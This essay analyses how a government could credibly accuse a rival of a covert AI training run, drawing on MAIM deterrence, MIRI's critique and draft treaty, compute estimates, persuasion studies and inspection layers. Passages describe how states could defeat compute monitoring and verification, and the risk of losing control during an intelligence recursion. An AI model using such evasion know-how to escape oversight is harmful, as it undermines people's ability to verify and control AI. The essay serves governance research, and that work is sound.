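25 megawatts × 300 days × 0.9 grams ≈ 6.8 kilograms a year

The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. An ally that accepted the estimate of the reactor's power could therefore calculate that Syria might eventually have produced enough plutonium for roughly one bomb a year.

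| | Missiles in Cuba | Reactor at Al Kibar | Secret training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| What remained to be done | Fit warheads and launch | Run the reactor, extract the plutonium, build and deliver a bomb | Finish the model, give it dangerous abilities, use it or lose control of it |
| What outsiders could calculate | Who was within range | Plutonium per year | Operations used in training |
| Time to possible harm | Hours | Years | Unknown |

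Nobody has a similar way to convert FLOP into harm. With the estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the hypothetical run, an ally knows roughly how much computation the rival used, but not whether the model could design a weapon or whom it could hurt. A model also has no range like a missile's, so voters can't look at a map to see whether they are in danger.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain how they think superintelligence could threaten other states. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and Dan Hendrycks co-wrote the paper that proposed deterring AI projects through the threat of sabotage (MAIM). They start with AI systems that do all AI research themselves, which they call an intelligence recursion. A state that started one could pull far ahead of its rivals. With sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers, it might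 quickly develop new weapons, such as better missile defenses, drones and cyberweapons, and might then no longer have to fear nuclear retaliation.

Researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. The essay replies that an intelligence recursion could turn a short lead into a very large one. That is possible, but nobody has yet observed such a process from start to finish, and a power estimate can't confirm the forecast.

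Hendrycks and Khoja describe a second kind of harm, which could happen without hostile intent. Humans would supervise very little during an intelligence recursion, so the state running it could lose control of the resulting AI, and that would endanger its own allies too. A government making this accusation would not have to prove what the rival's leaders wanted, but it would still have to show that the model in the building could start such a process.

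Suppose an ally is certain that the training run is happening. It sees a 50% chance that the model will gain seriously dangerous abilities, a 50% chance that the rival will then misuse it or lose control, and a 50% chance that defenses will fail. The chance of serious harm is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 13%. At least the first of these uncertainties would not apply to a missile ready to launch, so an ally could reasonably be less alarmed by the training run, even if it agreed with every claim about the building.

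But a 13% probability is still alarming when the possible harm is enormous. Under the same rule that sets how much certainty a court or government needs, an ally should act at that probability if it thinks the harm would be at least seven times as bad as acting needlessly. The extra steps lower the probability, but the ally must still estimate how much harm would follow if they all happened. Someone who assumes a large enough catastrophe can justify action at almost any probability, and could use the same argument against every large data center in the world.

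### Would a physical sign come too late?

The strongest reason for alarm before a weapon is visible is that nobody may see one in time. *Refining MAIM* (2025) makes this point in a critique of MAIM from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. The paper argues that acceptable uses of AI, such as writing software, are only a short step from a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal.

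A reactor gives other states more time than a data center does, because inspectors might detect each remaining step toward a bomb. The owner of a trained model could switch it from commercial programming to looking for weaknesses in a foreign power grid without changing anything on the data center's roof. An ally could therefore reasonably wait for proof of a weapon in Syria's case, but the same wait could be disastrous with covert AI compute.

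However, an ally can't use the speed of the last steps as evidence that the rival is close to taking them. MIRI also says that developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that they can extend a model's abilities considerably after training. If developers can't predict how well their own model will find software vulnerabilities, a foreign government can't predict it by counting cooling towers. This uncertainty weakens the accusation but makes it riskier to ignore, and the two effects don't obviously cancel out.

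### Is compute a good guide to danger?

A critic could accept that some AI projects are dangerous and still reject the use of chips to identify them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this argument about MAIM, which requires each state to watch the other's progress. The essay says compute, chips and data centers may be unreliable proxies for progress, because new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient use of data could matter as much, and none of these is visible from space.

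A government could overestimate or underestimate a rival's AI progress. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China was surging ahead, when China was actually preparing a nationwide cloud service. Or it might miss a powerful new architecture because the number of chips hadn't changed unusually. Progress could also come in sudden jumps and across many laboratories, so even accurate chip counts might be out of date or incomplete.

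The essay's main example is R1, a model DeepSeek released in January 2025 that surprised American officials and financial markets. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which it reported training on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in about two months. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the cluster would have drawn about 2.7 megawatts, far below the roughly 10 megawatts needed for satellites to detect a data center reliably. A government that judged Chinese AI by its largest buildings would have had no reason to notice this cluster.

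DeepSeek's reported figures left out earlier research and experiments, which also take chips. Compute still matters when methods become more efficient, because developers can use those methods on large clusters too. If two developers know the same methods, the one with fifty times as many chips can usually train a better model. Compute is therefore a reasonable guide to what a developer could attempt, though it is a poor measure of what the developer has achieved.

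A government can honestly say that a rival with 100,000 hidden chips can carry out a large project in secret. But if it says the chips show that the rival is close to superintelligence, the essay's objection is hard to answer.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt their proposals. They argue for better ways of checking because states that can't see what their rivals are doing may attack too early or by mistake. That is a fair defense of their framework, which the essay itself calls a necessary starting point. But it doesn't make chip counts more informative, and an ally that must decide on sanctions this month can't wait for better methods.

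They also argue that a rival would amply confirm its belligerent intentions if it protected its project and refused both transparency and negotiation, even under growing pressure. A state that turned down several reasonable compromises would certainly look worse than one that refused once. But an innocent state may also protect a data center from someone who is threatening to sabotage it, so the pressure itself could produce the behavior that the accuser then cites as proof.

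### Which line did the rival cross?

MIRI's main complaint about MAIM is that it lacks a clear red line, the point at which a state would trigger a response. MIRI thinks a good red line is one that a state must cross before committing the forbidden act, that others can monitor, and that governments can state clearly. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the red line. MIRI replies that this comes very late, and that a state could approach it in small steps, each too minor to justify a response. AI systems already help researchers, and their share of the work could grow with no obvious moment when humans stopped doing it.

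MIRI also finds the argument circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but they would need inspections to know whether a rival had crossed the line that justifies sabotage. A public accusation partly solves this problem. A government that doesn't know what a building is for can ask to inspect it with much less proof than it would need to threaten to destroy it, though the rival can still refuse.

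Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line does not have to be exact. The United States has never said precisely how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and they argue that no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Similarly, laws use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence what people do. Governments can make the line clearer over time through talks or, in the worst case, by taking the first steps against a project.

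Vague limits can probably deter, since a rival that is unsure where the limit is may stay well away from it. But vagueness is much less useful when a government publishes an accusation, because other countries have to decide whether the rival has already done something wrong. If nobody has said how much compute is too much, or which kind of research is forbidden, each ally can choose the definition that requires the least of it.

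Hendrycks and Khoja concede that people do not yet widely view building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change as security officials understand the stakes, and they compare the idea to mutual assured destruction, which would have seemed absurd to many people in 1930. Until then, an accuser would have to persuade people both that developing superintelligence is a grave escalation and that the suspected building is being used for it.

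MIRI would prefer earlier limits, such as those on making advanced chips or on gathering them in large data centers. A big undeclared cluster would then be a violation in itself, and a power estimate would come close to proving the violation. But such limits would also delay useful AI.

### The accuser's own data centers

The rival could easily reply that the accuser does the same thing on a larger scale. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had 946 megawatts of IT power, about seven times the hypothetical secret site's 130 megawatts. An ally could ask why the secret site is a threat to the world if the larger one is not.

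The problem is worse for a government that uses Hendrycks and Khoja's argument. They name automated AI research as the activity most worth deterring, but they also say that most of the leading AI companies plan to pursue it. They quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic saying that a temporary lead could become "a durable advantage". An American government that called automated AI research in China an intolerable danger would have to explain why American companies could openly plan to do the same.

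It could answer that it trusts itself not to misuse the result. Its voters might agree, but Hendrycks and Khoja reject this kind of assurance, writing that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. The answer also does not address the risk of losing control, which exists even when intentions are good.

A better answer is that the secrecy itself is objectionable. When a company announces a large data center, journalists, investors, regulators and rival governments can ask what it is for, and outsiders can test the models it releases. Nobody can ask about a project they don't know exists. A state that hides a data center may also expect others to object if they find out.

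Kennedy faced a similar objection in 1962 because the United States openly kept nuclear missiles in Turkey, close to the Soviet Union. In his speech, he emphasized that the Soviet Union had installed its missiles in Cuba secretly and given false assurances about them. This helped him present the two deployments as different, but it did not end the comparison, and he privately agreed to remove the missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement.

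Secrecy is a weaker charge against an AI project than it was against those missiles. Companies hide training methods from competitors, and states, including the accuser, classify much of their military research. Openly owned data centers can also contain secret work, since the leading companies have unreleased models. An accuser that relied on secrecy alone would therefore need to show the rival had lied about the project or concealed it to an unusual degree.

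An accuser that builds large data centers itself would have a much stronger case if its rival had broken an agreement. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons when it accused Syria of hiding a reactor, but this did not excuse Syria, which had promised to declare its nuclear facilities. If both governments had agreed to declare their large data centers, the accuser could show that it had declared Colossus 2 and that the rival had not declared the remote site. Without an agreement, an ally has good reason to consider the accuser's own projects when judging the accusation.

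### A warning without a weapon or a proof

In December 2026, the American government warned people about AI without pointing to a physical threat or publishing proof. The warning concerned encryption, the mathematical methods that keep messages and payments secret. Many current methods would fail against a powerful enough quantum computer, which does not yet exist, so governments had already begun moving to "post-quantum" methods designed to resist one.

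*AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes two weeks of speculation, including false claims that AI had broken RSA, a method that protects much of the internet. Then, on November 30, Anthropic published four papers on a family of post-quantum methods. A panel of independent cryptographers found that the papers did not threaten any encryption in use, and the alarm seemed to be over.

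Two days later, three US agencies said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. They added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, notes that the agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms at risk.

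Some investors reacted quickly, without seeing a weapon, a victim or a published proof. Bitcoin, a digital currency that depends on encryption, fell from more than $59,000 to about $51,000 the next day, a two-year low, before recovering to above $54,000, according to CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why*. Unlike most people who hear about a foreign data center, these investors owned something that the discovery might make worthless.

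News outlets interpreted the warning very differently. Tangermann (2026), in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, went well beyond what the agency had written. The NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods but did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them, as Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds*. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, presented the NSA as disagreeing with the rest of the government, although the agency had also signed the joint statement. Readers had to work out for themselves that the two messages can both be true. Adversaries may be collecting encrypted data now to read later, so replacing the encryption can be urgent even if nobody can break it yet.

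Experts tried to fill in the missing details. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's guidance that the secret discovery might be a way to attack a common cryptographic method without a quantum computer. The well-known security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such method was broken, in the cryptographers' sense. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said people were reading too much into the advisories. Soghoian adds that many cryptographers distrust the NSA, and that those who knew the details had apparently promised secrecy.

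The NSA was therefore the most useful source of technical information, but much of its audience did not trust it. A government that disclosed a covert AI project through its intelligence services could easily end up in the same position. Its experts would know the most, but outsiders would search its statement for clues about what the government was hiding.

In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) thought rumor and hype could damage trust in secure communications more than the flaws themselves. She praised the independent panel but noted that people had taken news of its creation as a sign of catastrophe. Her reassurance relied largely on the panel's review of Anthropic's papers, a review that did not cover the private discoveries. Someone who had just watched experts dismiss one alarm could easily assume the experts had dismissed the next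 one too.

Britain accepted the American warning within a day. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, the country's cybersecurity agency, said the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms and said the agency had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Britain still kept its existing timetable, under which organizations should move their most important systems by the end of 2030, although Whitehouse used the news to insist that the deadlines were not optional.

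The warning had advantages that an accusation about a secret data center would lack. Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publicly supported the government's guidance, whereas the people who knew most about a rival's project would deny the accusation. The recommended action was also sensible whether or not the discovery was serious, whereas sanctions would not be sensible if the accused country turned out to be innocent. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but that businesses should move quickly anyway.

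Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that on December 6 the two companies said their unpublished findings posed no immediate threat to the public, but still recommended a faster move. The same day, VandeHei (2026) described what had happened in private in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The companies had not cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The government had asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

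If that account is right, a government could connect compute to a harm voters would understand in fairly few steps, which it can't do with the general argument about superintelligence. It could tell them that a rival with the right methods and 100,000 hidden chips might be able to read their messages. It would still have to show that the rival had the methods and was using the chips for this purpose. The rival could reply that American companies had this ability first, and that they and their government had kept it secret for months.

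## What could make the evidence more convincing?

Britain relied on what the United States had told it when it endorsed the American warning about encryption, so outsiders could not tell how much the endorsement added. A government that exposes a covert AI project would want confirmation from someone with separate evidence. It could also produce a witness or publish its methods and margins of error. Agreed limits and inspections would help more, but they need the rival's consent.

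### Confirmation from private analysts

Commercial satellites let private groups check accusations that only governments could once assess. In *Private Eyes in the Sky*, Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021) used survey experiments to test how this affects public opinion. Commercial images changed people's views, and they strengthened or weakened the effect of similar government information depending on what they showed. An accusation therefore becomes more persuasive if a private group's images show the building the accuser described, and less persuasive if they show an empty field.

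Epoch AI could play this part for the claim that the site exists, since it already estimates data centers' power from their cooling equipment. If the government published the location of the site it suspects, Epoch AI could check whether the building had cooling for about 130 megawatts. It could not determine what the chips were doing, so an honest statement from it might resemble the test-ban organization's statement on Lop Nur. The rival could then present Epoch AI's statement as a refusal to support the accusation.

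Confirmation is most convincing when it comes from someone who might have contradicted the accuser. Emily Tripp, the director of the conflict monitoring group Airwars, told the Columbia Journalism Review that her group had used images from the American company Planet to document harm from US actions in Yemen. Analysts who have documented such harm would be more credible when they agreed with Washington. According to CNAS (2022), commercial images of the war in Ukraine helped build public support for Ukraine and counter Russian misinformation, though pro-Russian actors could also exploit such images. But many of those images showed tanks and damaged buildings, which viewers could interpret more easily than a data center.

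A government might do better to let private analysts publish first. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* suggests that US Strategic Command probably knew about China's silos long before researchers found them, and that Washington may have kept quiet to protect its sources. But private groups would then decide when the public learns of the project, and their images may create pressure for a confrontation the government does not want. If it came out that the government had secretly told the researchers where to look, people would also doubt their independence.

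Private analysts also depend on companies that a government can influence. In 2026, American satellite companies restricted high-resolution images of Iran and the surrounding war zone after a request from the White House, according to SatNews' *Pentagon Enforces Commercial Satellite Blackout Over Middle East War Zone* (2026). The stated aim was to keep the images from adversaries, but the restrictions also made it harder for journalists and researchers to check claims about the war. A skeptic could reasonably ask whether Washington would allow the sale of images that undermined its case against a rival. Analysts could address this doubt by buying images from companies in several countries.

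### An accuser people trust

People's reactions to an accusation may also depend on who makes it. In *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, Chaudoin and Lim (2025) surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey, countries that are not firmly aligned with the West or its adversaries. Some participants read that the United States had accused Russia of war crimes in Ukraine, others read the same accusation from the International Criminal Court, and a control group read neither.

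On average, the American accusation made people less likely to believe that Russia had committed war crimes and less willing to support measures such as sanctions. The court's accusation generally moved opinion in the intended direction, but the average effects were often too small to distinguish from chance. It persuaded some groups, depending on what they already believed and how much they trusted the court.

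A simplified formula shows how an accusation can backfire on someone who is reasoning consistently. If *p* is the listener's belief before the accusation and *q* is the chance that the source is right, then:

Belief after the accusation = *p* × *q* ÷ [*p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)]

A listener who thinks there is a 60% chance that a country is hiding AI compute, and who trusts the accusing source to be right 80% of the time, moves to about 86% after hearing the accusation. If the listener thinks the source is right only 40% of the time, the estimate falls to 50%. Better satellite images would not help much in the second case, because the listener would doubt whatever the source said about them.

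Chaudoin and Lim also found that accusing Russia lowered people's trust in the United States as a source and raised their trust in the court. A government that publishes a weak case against an AI project may therefore make its next accusation less credible, even if that one has better evidence.

They recommend that governments make such accusations through international organizations. This would be difficult for AI at present because no international court or inspectorate is responsible for investigating secret training runs. A group of allied governments could publish a joint assessment instead, though people who distrust the United States may distrust its allies too. A trusted messenger could help with all three claims, but only if it had seen enough evidence to make them. An organization that merely repeated an American estimate would risk its own reputation.

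### Witnesses, chips and shipping papers

Testimony or documents from inside the project could directly support claims about what the compute is used for, which satellite images cannot do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programs as relatively simple and ready to use, but says their effectiveness depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. That gives investigators a manageable number of people to interview, but also makes it easier for a state to work out who talked.

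The danger to the witness is serious. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear center at Dimona, gave The Sunday Times photographs he had taken inside it. Experts who studied them concluded that Israel had many more nuclear weapons than outsiders had thought. Israeli agents abducted Vanunu in Rome before the newspaper published the story, and he spent 18 years in prison. A government could protect an engineer by paraphrasing her account, but the public would then have to rely on the government's word again.

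Witnesses can also lie. Colin Powell's 2003 account of mobile weapons laboratories in Iraq relied mainly on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted making the story up. A second witness who did not know the first would reduce this risk, and so would a claim that others could check, such as the date the building's chillers arrived. Interior photographs could at least show that a witness had been inside.

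Customs officers could seize some of the smuggled chips and show them to journalists. This would prove that someone was smuggling chips, but to estimate how many reached the building, analysts would need to know what share of shipments the officers catch. If officers had seized 2,000 chips and normally caught a tenth of shipments, smugglers would have sent about 20,000. If they caught a fiftieth, the total would be about 100,000. Nobody is likely to know this share well, so showing the chips would make the accusation more vivid but wouldn't make the estimate much more accurate.

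The government might also publish copies of invoices and shipping papers. Harris and Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Is a Picture Worth 280 Characters?*, tested whether a document's appearance matters. In June 2023, they told 1,511 Americans about a leaked US intelligence assessment that described Russian involvement in chemical attacks in Syria. Some saw a mock document with an official seal and serial number, and others read the same content as plain text.

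The mock document had no significant effect on whether people believed Russia had supplied the weapons, but it made them more likely to doubt that the document was real. The researchers got the same result with a second sample when they replaced Russia with North Korea. They suspect people noticed the lack of classification markings, or did not expect an online survey to show them a genuine leak.

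The same participants also read a threat from the president to Iran, either as a realistic tweet or as plain text. The tweet seemed to increase support for the president's handling of the crisis, but the effect did not replicate in a new sample of 1,206 people. Neither experiment compared a leak with an official statement, so neither shows which people would trust more. They do suggest that a government would gain little from making its evidence look official. It would probably do better to publish the serial numbers from the shipping papers, which the chips' manufacturer could compare with its own records.

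### Publishing the methods and the margin of error

A government could also explain how it calculated its figures and how far off they might be. This would mainly support the claims about the facility's existence and size, because outside experts could repeat the calculation with their own images. Epoch AI already publishes its formulas and mistakes.

Publishing an estimate as a range may not make it much less convincing, because people seem to tolerate uncertainty fairly well. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments, one of them on the BBC's news website, in which some people saw figures with a margin of error and others saw the figures alone. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers. The figures concerned subjects such as unemployment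 and immigration, though, and no foreign government was trying to discredit them. If a government said that a training run used between 2.2 × 10^26 and 4.3 × 10^26 operations, the rival could say that even the accuser was unsure.

A government could strengthen its case further by testing its method in public. Before making any accusation, it could publish estimates of the computing power at twenty data centers whose owners had agreed to reveal the true figures afterwards. If it gave an 80% range for each site, about sixteen of the true figures should fall within their ranges. An ally could then judge the estimate for the secret site by the method's record instead of the accuser's reputation. The test would work best if some of the owners were foreign, because the rival could otherwise say that American companies had helped their government pass.

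Publishing the method would also show the rival how to defeat it. A state that knew analysts counted fans could put cooling equipment under a roof, discharge heat into a river or install extra fans at harmless sites. The government could limit the damage by publishing only what private analysts already know, since Epoch AI's documentation is already public.

A margin of error can mislead people if it leaves out the largest source of doubt. An estimate of 130 megawatts, give or take 40%, doesn't account for the chance that the building is a commercial data center, and people could overlook that chance because the estimate looks precise. The government should therefore state its confidence in each of the three claims separately, as the American officials did with Al Kibar. Few governments would like to announce low confidence in the most important claim, but a government that left it out would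 look worse if the judgment leaked later.

### A limit that the chips themselves would break

Unlike these remedies, a treaty could change what the accuser has to prove. MIRI's 2025 draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. States would have 120 days to declare the location, type and quantity of AI chips in every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, and would have to let inspectors monitor the chips. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, and few individuals own that many. A training run on 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24.

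Under these rules, a hidden cluster would be a violation even if it were used only to answer customers' questions. The draft also requires states to assume that unauthorized AI development above the limits aims at superintelligence. The question of danger would be largely settled too, because members would have accepted the danger when they signed.

The uncertainty in the compute estimates would also matter much less. The hypothetical site has more than 6,000 times the number of chips that a state could keep undeclared. At 40% of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 operations in about seven hours:

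10^24 ÷ (100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40) ≈ 25,000 seconds

The lowest estimate for the 90-day run, about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, is 40 times the cap, so the run would still be illegal if critics disputed every input. The draft also includes a rule for counting operations in different number formats, which would settle one of the disagreements that can double an estimate.

A numerical limit works less well when the suspected activity is close to it. The draft cites the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical caps. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded this limit. That accusation depended on how analysts converted seismic readings into yields, and many seismologists thought the official method overestimated Soviet yields. An accusation about a cluster of 20 chips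 could cause a similar dispute.

The accuser would still have to show that the building contained AI chips rather than ordinary computers, so the chip records and any witnesses would remain important. An ally might agree that the rival had broken the treaty but still see no emergency.

Outsiders would also miss most small violations. According to the draft, investigators should be able to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and probably those with 10,000, but it is unclear whether they could find sites with 1,000, and the search could become quite difficult below 100. The limit would also become less effective as training methods improved. If training keeps getting three times as efficient every year, 16 chips could do the work of 144 after two years, and keeping the original level of control would mean lowering the limit to about two chips. MIRI therefore proposes restricting AI research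 as well, which many governments would find even harder to accept than the limits on chips.

The largest drawback is that the accuser would have to obey the treaty too. Its cap is below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used to train V3, so it would forbid much of what American and Chinese companies now do openly. MIRI acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

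Requiring states to declare large data centers, without capping training, would be much less burdensome and would still make a hidden site a violation. The draft mentions a gradual version, in which states would first declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and then those with more than 10,000. An agreement limited to these declarations would cover the hypothetical site and match what satellites can reliably detect. A violation would not show that the site was dangerous, but the accuser could at least say that the rival had broken a promise.

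### What inspectors could establish

Inspectors could resolve more questions about covert AI compute than any outside observer could. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six kinds of evidence ("layers") for checking how a state uses large numbers of AI chips. It treats satellite images and public sources only as supplements to these.

| Layer | What it could show | Main weakness |
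|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | What the chips computed | Unsolved technical problems and suppliers that states may not trust |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | Whether a cluster ran only the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors that measure power use, for example | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Unsolved technical problems |
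| Whistleblower programs | Hidden sites or false declarations | Staff may be few or loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Hidden sites or false declarations | Staff may lie without being detected |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites or false declarations | Other states can't easily check it |

States could combine layers of verification to catch more violations. If each of three layers had a 50% chance of detecting a violation and they worked independently, a violator would escape all three only one time in eight. But the layers may not be fully independent. Whistleblower programs and interviews depend on the same employees, so a loyal staff could defeat both. The technical layers would avoid this weakness, but according to the study, states could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

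Most of the technical layers would also need time to collect data, but inspectors responding to an accusation would be entering a building for the first time. They could interview the staff, count the chips to settle whether they existed, and install sensors to monitor their later use. But the sensors could not show what the chips had done in the previous 90 days, so the inspectors would have to look for logs or a stored copy of the model, which the rival might have deleted or moved.

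If inspectors found a model, testing it would address the claim that it is dangerous. The rival would not want foreigners to copy the model, so the study suggests using Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets two parties run an agreed test without showing each other their data. The inspectors might learn only whether the model had passed. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. The study warns that current versions can probably be hacked, and the tests are still imperfect measures of what a model can do.

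MIRI's draft lets a state request a challenge inspection when it suspects a violation. The procedure follows one in the Chemical Weapons Convention that no state used in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps partly because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and help the accused. The draft also has the United States and China approve challenge inspections through an Executive Council, which generally decides by consensus. If that rule applied, either country could block an inspection of its own data center.

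### What a refusal would mean

A state that refuses an inspection today can say it is protecting trade secrets or military work. Suppose an ally thinks there is a 50% chance that a building houses a secret training run. The ally expects a guilty state to refuse an inspection 95% of the time and an innocent one 80% of the time. A refusal then raises that probability only to about 54%.

An agreement with confidential tests would give an innocent state less reason to refuse. If the ally expected such a state to refuse only 10% of the time, the same refusal would raise the probability to about 90%. According to the study, states under an agreement could also treat a refusal as a violation in itself and presume that it hides a more serious one, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption would be fair only if the inspection protected the rival's secrets. Otherwise, it would punish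 a state for guarding information that the accuser would also refuse to share.

Inspectors might still find ambiguous evidence, such as a deleted log or more chips than the rival could explain. For such cases, the study suggests increasingly serious steps. States could ask for clarification, begin a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks, ask for the cluster to be paused or impose partial penalties. An ally that would want to be 80% sure before imposing sanctions could ask for clarification when it is only 20% sure, because a mistaken question does little harm. But each step takes time, and a 90-day training run could finish while the two governments were still exchanging letters.
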